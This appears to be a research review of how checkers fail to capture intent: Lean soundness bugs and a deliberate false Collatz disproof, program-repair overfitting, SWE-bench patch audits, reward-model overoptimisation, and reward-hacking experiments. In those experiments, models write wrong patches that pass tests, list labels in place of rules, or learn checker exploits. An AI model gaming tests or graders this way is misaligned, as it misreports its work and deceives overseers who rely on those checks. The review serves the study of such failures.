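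*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation to keep the AI agent testing the code from learning about the proofs and giving up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory faults in the verified code.

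They did find two faults elsewhere. The archive parser, which had no theorems, relied on the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an extremely large array, the runtime could reserve too little memory, and data would then overflow into neighbouring memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

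The clean result for the verified code is probably due more to Lean's type system than to the theorems, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, most of which the type system already prevents. The fuzzing did not test whether the theorems describe what users want from a compression library.

| Where the fault lay | Distributed systems | CompCert, without crashes | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
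| Specification omits a condition | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Specification states a condition wrongly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified surroundings | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The categories can overlap. The table lists lean-zip's parser under unverified surroundings, but it could also count as a case of missing specification, since nobody had stated what the parser should do with a false header.

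### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. The teaching text *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) notes that it cannot guarantee the statement means what the mathematician intended.

The Collatz conjecture shows how small the difference between a formal statement and the intended one can be. It concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and then repeats with the result. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Nobody has proved or refuted this. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0. The statement "every natural number eventually reaches 1" is therefore false, because half of 0 is 0 and the procedure stays there forever. An AI system could write a valid refutation of this version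 in a few lines.

Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's chat that a proof can also be worthless if the variables declared before the theorem are inconsistent with one another, because any theorem then follows. He described such tricks by AI systems as rare so far. A language model did something similar in programming when it proved that a program returning an empty list met the circular specification that Bursuc and colleagues reported.

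How hard it is to spot a wrong theorem statement depends more on its definitions than on the length of the proof. Anthropic has announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that takes 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The theorem fits on one line and concerns only whole numbers and their powers, so a reader can check the statement without reading the proof. A theorem about more specialised objects may depend on many definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning.

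### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean relies on a kernel, a program that checks every finished proof, so that errors elsewhere in the system should not matter. A soundness bug is a fault that lets such a checker accept a false theorem.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with the help of AI. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 announced a corrected version.

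Lean's kernel did not check part of one kind of data-type definition. Only a metaprogram (code that constructs definitions and proofs) could trigger the fault, because Lean's ordinary front end does check that part.

Kumar had used the bug knowingly, while publicising a new company that uses Candle, a verified proof checker he had helped write. The episode shows that somebody working with an AI model could get a false theorem past a checker that developers might also use to reward models. It is not a case of a model cheating in training, since Kumar knew about the bug.

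The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker by Chris Bailey. Nanoda performed the check that the kernel left out, but had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug separately, and its fix came out a week before the report on the kernel. Kumar's disproof exploited both faults. He thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the kernel, suggested that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had only recently become available.

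The Lean developers conclude that checking a proof with an independent kernel still works, since getting an invalid proof past both checkers required two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) instead stresses that rechecking was not sufficient in this case.

How much a second checker helps depends on how independent it is of the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the kernel. Even separately written checkers are independent only in their accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, then one invalid proof in a million passes both. But someone who knows a bug in each may be able to construct an invalid proof that passes both.

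Brossard quotes a comment on the Collatz case by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator: "This is going to keep happening." Several similar bugs came to light that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026. It did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. The release note of 10 August lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected Comparator as well, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The release note of 21 August describes further fixes to the kernel.

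Trail of Bits, a security company, found a fault outside Lean's kernel that led to a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's logical definition of one text-handling function disagreed with the compiled version, so a user who relied on both could derive a contradiction. Lean lists trust in the compiler as an additional axiom among a proof's assumptions, so users can see when a proof depends on it. The Lean team fixed the memory error behind the fault about three hours after the report and the remaining disagreement within five days.

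### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many verified programs and proofs have hidden faults, including those nobody has examined closely. The number of known faults also depends on how hard people look. No one reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. The 2026 reports on Lean 4 may reflect a more complicated kernel, stronger tools for finding bugs, or both.

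Some kinds of fault are also easier to notice than others. Nine of the 11 shim-layer faults in the distributed systems made servers crash or hang, but neither specification fault caused visible misbehaviour. Fonseca and colleagues found the one in IronFleet only because they had their own expectation of what the system should guarantee. The count of 2 specification faults out of 16 may therefore understate how common such faults are. They also caution against generalising from three systems and note that they may have missed faults in other trusted components.

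The 105,823,818 test runs on lean-zip found no memory faults in the verified code, but they don't rule such faults out. If the runs had been independent random samples of ordinary use, this result would put the rate of memory faults below about one in 35 million runs, with 95% confidence. But fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. The same tests found only four inputs that crashed the program, about one per 26 million runs, yet someone who knows about the parser's fault can crash it every time.

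### A bet on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods publicly bet $256 on whether expert reviewers would quickly catch a false proof. The claim is that within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and that nobody will find the flaw for at least 48 hours, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

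Both expect more soundness bugs, and both expect AI systems to exploit them. They disagree about the reviewers.

The person betting on the claim has worked in formal methods and computer security. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving because a computer can check every answer. He also argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He suspects that training may already have uncovered some of the known bugs in Lean, though he has no confirmed case. His experience in security has made him wary of guarantees. Attackers have exploited the physics of memory chips, which proofs about software normally take for granted, and people often fail to understand deliberately obscure code.

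His opponent writes Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics. He thinks that exploits are brittle and that Lean gives reviewers many ways to expose them. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that tampers with Lean usually has to use a few distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. Reviewers can also export a finished proof as data that cannot run code and inspect it in a fresh copy of Lean.

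He is less confident about an exploit hidden in a very large proof, since language models can produce 100 million lines of code. He admits that he has given little thought to theorem statements that are subtly wrong. These may be the greater threat to his side of the bet, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem may contain nothing brittle or suspicious.

The Collatz disproof gives him some support. Three days passed before anyone reported the underlying bug, but even the specialist betting against him says everyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was cheating. But experts have good reason to suspect a sudden refutation of a famous conjecture. The bet covers only proofs that attract their attention, and a training run may check far more proofs than experts could read.

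## Program repair and coding agents judged by test suites

Automated program repair is a counterexample loop in which the checker is just a test suite. A repair tool starts with a faulty program that fails at least one test. It proposes a patch (a change to the code), runs the tests, and tries again until a patch passes them all. The checker never searches for new inputs, so a patch that passes can still do anything on inputs outside the suite.

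Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the test suite and "correct" if it also does what the developers intended. The gap between the two is usually called overfitting. Researchers measure it either by running the patches on held-out tests, which the repair tool never used, or by having people read them. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that until studies like the two below, researchers mostly counted plausible patches and seldom judged repair tools by correctness.

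### Repair by deletion

GenProg, the tool that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, was also reported to fix 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two similar tools in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They checked whether each patched program produced the correct output on the test inputs, then judged whether the patches that passed had removed the defect. They had a test that exposed the fault for each patch that hadn't.

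| Tool | Patches examined | Right output on every test input | Equivalent to one deletion or early exit | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Most of the patches gave wrong output even on the test inputs. The tools had accepted them because the test scripts did not require correct output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and the tool ran it with the patched version. A patch that crashed the script could therefore count as a success.

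The other wrong patches passed because the suites tested too little. Often only one test used a faulty feature, so deleting the feature made the failure go away without breaking other tests. One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Passing the test suites was therefore poor evidence of repair, since a tool that couldn't write new code did at least as well.

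Qi and colleagues suggest that the same suites may be adequate for human programmers because people understand the application and want the patch to be right. The gap in IronFleet's specification was harmless for the same reason.

### Measuring the gap with held-out tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), avoided relying on human judgement by using programs that each had two independent test suites. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs, all submitted by students as homework. The instructor had written one suite from the requirements. The researchers produced the other mainly with KLEE, a tool that generates tests that exercise every branch of a reference solution.

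GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) repaired the programs using the instructor's tests. For both tools, the median patch that passed all of these tests passed only 75% of the held-out generated tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break behaviour covered by the held-out tests than to fix it.

Patches overfitted much more when the two suites swapped roles. In one case, a student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers but failed on (2, 0, 1). GenProg's patch made the program return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The patch passed the generated suite because (2, 0, 1) is the only test there whose second number is smaller than its first, and its third number is the median. On the instructor's test (6, 2, 8), the patched program returns 8, although the original program had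 correctly returned 6.

The students' final versions also overfitted, often failing held-out tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' results and the tools'. Combining several patches by majority vote brought little or no improvement.

Le, Thung and colleagues found in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* that tools that use the meaning of the code to construct a patch also overfit.

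Held-out tests can miss gaps, because a patch may be wrong on inputs that neither suite contains. A failed held-out test shows a gap only if the test is correct.

### Coding agents on SWE-bench

Coding agents are language models that read a code base, edit it and run commands. The benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives them real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The checker runs tests that fail before the official fix and pass after it, plus tests of behaviour that should stay the same. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems that human experts screened in 2024.

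Agents don't see the tests that decide their score, so unlike GenProg, they aren't searching for a patch that passes those tests. A wrong patch that passes is usually an ordinary mistake that the tests don't catch.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined passing patches from three systems, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the counts. Of 877 patches, 68 failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests, not just the ones the benchmark uses. The researchers also generated inputs on which a patch and the official fix behave differently. These inputs flagged 260 patches, including 215 that the full set of developer tests had not caught.

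A patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 8 were wrong because of faulty additional changes. In other cases, a vague problem report had misled the agent.

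For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers came from three projects, and the patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

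Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points higher when judged by tests than when judged by maintainers.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These patches count as a gap only if the intent includes readable code, which maintainers want but these tests don't check. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at their main task. The later change from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality.

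METR does not regard the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after a review. Better prompting might also remove many of the faults.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Test suites can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems had flaws that cause the tests to reject correct solutions.

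In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem report, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the problem report. One report described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

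These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and overly strict tests are one cause of failure. The audit would also tend to miss problems with lax tests, since models would be more likely to pass them. It found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, which is already more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated for the whole set.

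Tests that require more than the problem description asks for can reward a model for knowing the official answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software release introduced it. A correct solution by somebody who had never seen that release would probably have failed the tests.

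OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The auditors also looked for tests that accept incomplete solutions. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could not find such tests in the rest.

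### Writing wrong patches on purpose

The studies so far examined patches meant to be correct. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that change a program's behaviour but still pass the existing tests. A task counted as "hackable" if the model produced at least one such patch.

In the first round, this worked on 9 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the next two rounds, the model received the logs of its earlier failures and succeeded on five more, for a total of 14 tasks, or about 29%. On R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training, this worked on 4 of 16 tasks in a single round.

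In the later rounds, the counterexample loop works against the designer. Each failing test reveals behaviour that the checker covers, and the model searches for a wrong patch that passes that test. But the model also had more attempts in those rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the five additional tasks depended on the logs.

The rates are also uncertain because the 14 tasks come from only two projects and a stronger attacker might find more. However, running the tests confirms that a patch passes but not that it is wrong, so the described procedure relies on the model to produce incorrect patches. The 51 undecided cases above show that a change in behaviour can be hard to classify.

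Rajan combines several measurements into an environment quality score, intended to help developers choose tasks for training:

EQS = 0.35·V + 0.30·(1 − H) + 0.20·F₁ + 0.15·D.

V measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and H is the share of deliberately wrong patches that pass. F₁ measures how well a learned judge agrees with the result of running the code, and D uses other models' results to estimate how much a model could learn from the task. All four lie between 0 and 1. Tasks that score above 0.70 are kept, those below 0.40 are dropped, and the rest need repair.

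Rajan chose the weights by judgement, not by experiment. A task that accepts one wrong patch in three loses only 0.10 through H and can still score well. Although 14 tasks were hackable, only 12 fell outside the "keep" group, so at least two hackable tasks were kept. A developer who worries mainly about gaps might prefer to look at H alone.

Rajan also compared 134 model submissions on the same tasks. Among tasks of similar difficulty for humans, models passed the hackable ones about 14 percentage points more often than the others. Rajan takes this as a sign that models actually produce wrong patches that pass. However, the comparison uses only pass rates, which could also be higher because correct solutions are easier to find on those tasks. All 134 comparisons use the same 14 hackable and 35 other tasks, so the large number of models provides little evidence about whether the difference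 would hold for new tasks.

### Whether more tests close the gap

Adding tests can remove wrong patches but doesn't by itself produce correct ones. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 (95%) were wrong. If new tests rejected half of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones, 91% of the remaining patches would still be wrong. If 10% of an agent's passing patches were wrong, the same filtering would reduce that share to about 5%.

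Qi and colleagues fixed GenProg's test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches. The better suite made GenProg report failure instead of false success, which is safer for the user, but the defects were still not repaired.

One possible reason is that GenProg had few correct patches to find. Another tool's candidates included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only 3 of those patches were among GenProg's candidates. GenProg's search also had little guidance because most of the programs failed only one test, so a patch either passed everything or scored no better than the original program.

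Later studies of repair tools reached similar conclusions. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) concludes that wrong patches that pass the tests so outnumber correct ones that a tool with a weak test suite and a nearly random search needs some other source of information to find the correct ones. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) studied 224 bugs and found that automatically generated tests could change which patch the tool produced, but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

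More tests helped in Smith and colleagues' experiment, where patches built with a larger part of the instructor's suite passed more held-out tests. They can also help filter the work of coding agents. According to Rajan, the strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected 19.71% of agent patches that had passed the original tests.

However, new tests can be over-restrictive. When Rajan had a model write additional tests, 65 of 105 failed on the official fix. One required a function that encodes special characters to decode them instead. Running each test on the official fix catches such mistakes, but it doesn't catch tests that require an accidental detail of that fix, as the `get_annotation` test does.

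### Human review as the reference

A reviewer can reject a patch for a reason nobody thought to put in a test, but reviewers disagree and make mistakes. The maintainers in METR's study refused about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. They were at a disadvantage because the problems were old and they could not run the usual automatic checks. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Dividing the average acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, the rate for human patches, corrects for this inconsistency only if it affects both kinds of patch equally.

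Some studies have no measure of disagreement between analysts. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), a single analyst, who was also an author, judged each patch, and nobody checked the verdict.

Several reviewers can also miss the same fault. Three experts examined every problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified to exclude unfair tests, but the later audit still found about 82 problems with serious flaws. The audit had more reviewers per problem, and they knew that a strong model had struggled with the problems they were checking.

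METR's maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, and METR's sample is small. Even if the 27 problems were chosen at random, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

Human judgement is most reliable when a patch is badly wrong. Qi and colleagues report that the correct behaviour was clear for every defect they examined, and many of the patches had deleted a feature. Judgement is much less reliable when a problem report does not specify the desired behaviour. The official fix then represents one developer's choice, and another patch may make a different, equally reasonable choice. A maintainer can decide which behaviour the project should have, but an agent that had only the report could not have known which one the maintainer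 would choose.

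## Experiments with a fixed reward model or grader

Human review is too slow to follow the gap between what the checker accepts and what the designer wants through a whole training run, so researchers track it with two checkers. A fixed proxy guides the search. A gold reward model or a set of held-out tests stands in for the designer's intent and has no influence on the search. The researchers plot both scores against the amount of search. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, the search has begun to exploit the difference between the two checkers.

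### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known version of this design is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained the proxies on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

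The gold score rose at first and later fell. As their measure of search, Gao and colleagues used d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

Here α governs the early rise and β the later decline, and both can differ between methods and proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve loses its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

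Larger proxies had a smaller β, which postpones the decline. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles both the highest possible gain and the distance d at which it occurs. KL is the square of d, so doubling d would move a peak at n = 100 to about n = 5 million. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same data did not.

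Other changes made less difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. The gold score at a given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

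"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure of which method has optimised harder. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak score under the gold reward model.

If the proxy's error had been independent and normally distributed, it would have slowed the rise in gold score without reversing it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data and the proxy scores them inaccurately.

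The gold model is only a substitute for people. If human raters prefer answers that merely look good, a gold model trained on their choices will also score those answers highly, and the measured gap will not include this error. The proxies and the gold model were also both built on GPT-3 networks, so any errors they share would make the measured gap too small.

### What later replications changed

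Some training methods fit the language model directly to a set of human preferences, without a separate reward model. A fixed set of preferences can be overoptimised in this way, just as a fixed reward model can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Longer answers often score higher, but correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *RePO* (2025) reports that the formula also fits another such method well, even with a different measure of search in place of KL.

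*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a gold model to study what happens when developers retrain the reward model between rounds.

The 2022 experiments left open exactly how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

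This peak grew slowly, roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds only about 80% as much as going from 600 to 6,000 did.

Aouad and colleagues derive the same pattern from a model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected gain can be no more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

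where K is the permitted divergence and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. When K is the smaller term, more data does not raise the limit. When K is the larger term, more search does not raise it. They conclude that developers should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The experiment supports slow growth more firmly than it supports this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to be reliable. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The trend persisted when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

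The theory also doesn't account for the decline after the peak. The ideal proxy in its proof predicts the true reward as well as the data allow, so optimising it harder can only help or make no difference, but real proxies are less accurate. The peak is also hard to find in practice, because Aouad and colleagues located it with the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. They leave training a language model against the proxies and using human preferences to future work.

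### Resampling against weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues ran their resampling experiment on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The ordinary tests served as the checker, and extended tests determined which programs were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that the extended version of HumanEval has 80 times as many tests as the original. Some weak models could not match one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

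The researchers collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. They used these programs to estimate each model's ceiling, the accuracy it would reach with unlimited retries. A minority of tasks with particularly poor tests caused most of the difference between weak and strong models.

Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, much like the half-and-half mixture in the earlier example. With more retries, the share of false accepts rose much faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

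Ten of the false accepts were inspected by hand. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. These look like ordinary mistakes that weak tests missed. The programs also tended to be less readable than correct ones.

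The extended tests also have faults. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks don't specify how a program should handle unusual inputs, such as an empty list. Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed extended ones were wrong on inspection. The true ceilings on MBPP may therefore be higher than the measured ones.

Strong models produced fewer false accepts, but a checker can miss a larger share of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that judges answers without a reference solution. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% of those from a stronger one. Suppose the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that right answers always pass. Wrong answers then make up about 43% of the weak model's accepted answers and 8% of the strong model's, because the strong model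 makes far fewer mistakes.

If a checker's strictness is adjustable, a system that can make many attempts can use the strictest setting, reject almost every answer, and wait for one that passes. Gupta and Joshi report a theoretical result that the accuracy such a search can reach depends on how the checker behaves at settings where hardly any wrong answers pass. Experiments with few attempts cannot predict that accuracy.

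### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker whose weak point is its criterion for a correct answer. Models received descriptions of trains and their cars, with labels showing whether each train went east or west. The instructions explicitly asked for the general rule behind the labels, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car".

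Many rules can be right, so the ordinary checker only tests whether an answer labels every train in the task correctly. The answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" passes this test without containing any rule. GPT-5 wrote a less obvious version in the form of a rule, which said that a train goes east if it has any one of a list of individual cars.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues graded every answer a second time on a copy of the task in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colours and other properties. The new names break an answer that only lists names, without affecting a real rule. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the second one.

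They ran the test on 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The following results are for the 250 hardest tasks:

| Model | Solved under the stricter check | Shortcuts | Approximate share of shortcuts among answers the ordinary check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
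| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 60% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

On the easiest tasks, all the models together took only two shortcuts. GPT-5 nano solved 99% of those tasks and took none.

Helff and colleagues associate shortcuts with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, since the models they classify as trained without it never took one. They had to presume which training method OpenAI used for its models. Such training doesn't always produce shortcuts. OLMo-3, an openly available model, was trained this way and took none, while OLMo-3.1, which was trained this way for longer, took 13 across all levels.

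The comparison between models also can't show where the habit came from, since a model may write down the known labels simply because it has found no rule. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, differing only in whether the reward came from the ordinary checker or the stricter one. When the ordinary checker gave the reward, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the stricter checker gave the reward, the difference stayed close to zero.

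This is good evidence that the lax checker caused the shortcuts in that model, although it comes from a single pair of runs on one kind of task. The near-zero difference shows that the second copy did not learn to list names, but the stricter checker may still have gaps. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its properties and join the descriptions with "or". As long as no westbound train has the same properties as an eastbound one, this answer would still be accepted after the renaming, even though it is no better than a list of names.

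### Training runs with little exploitation

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking on purpose and largely failed. The researchers assembled about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with a checker vulnerable to it. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. A harder one was to change the test inputs so that the checker computed its expected answers from the altered values. Hints in the problem descriptions made it possible in principle to work out each exploit. A second, secure checker, which did not affect the reward, showed when a program had passed only because of a fault in the first.

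The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. In EleutherAI's example run, the difference between the two checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that difference overstates the hacking, because many of the programs that contributed to it were genuine but faulty attempts that the weaker tests happened to accept.

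Next, the researchers trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit over from one programming problem to another, which would explain the slow learning in the earlier runs. But the group's budget limited the runs, and longer training might have changed the result, as it may have for OLMo-3.1.

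Gupta and Joshi report a similar outcome with MBPP's ordinary tests, which accept some wrong programs. Training against these tests raised the reward by about 8 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. False accepts did not become more common over 800 training steps, probably because each weak test suite accepted a different kind of wrong program, so the model had no single trick to reuse on other problems.

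### When models exploit a checker

A checker's error rate is a poor guide to how much damage it does. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker reversed the correct reward on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. The reversals followed no pattern that the model could learn to use.

Errors that the model can trigger are much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues added such errors to a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the word "python" triggered a false accept, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the unaltered checker. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward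 the trigger brought.

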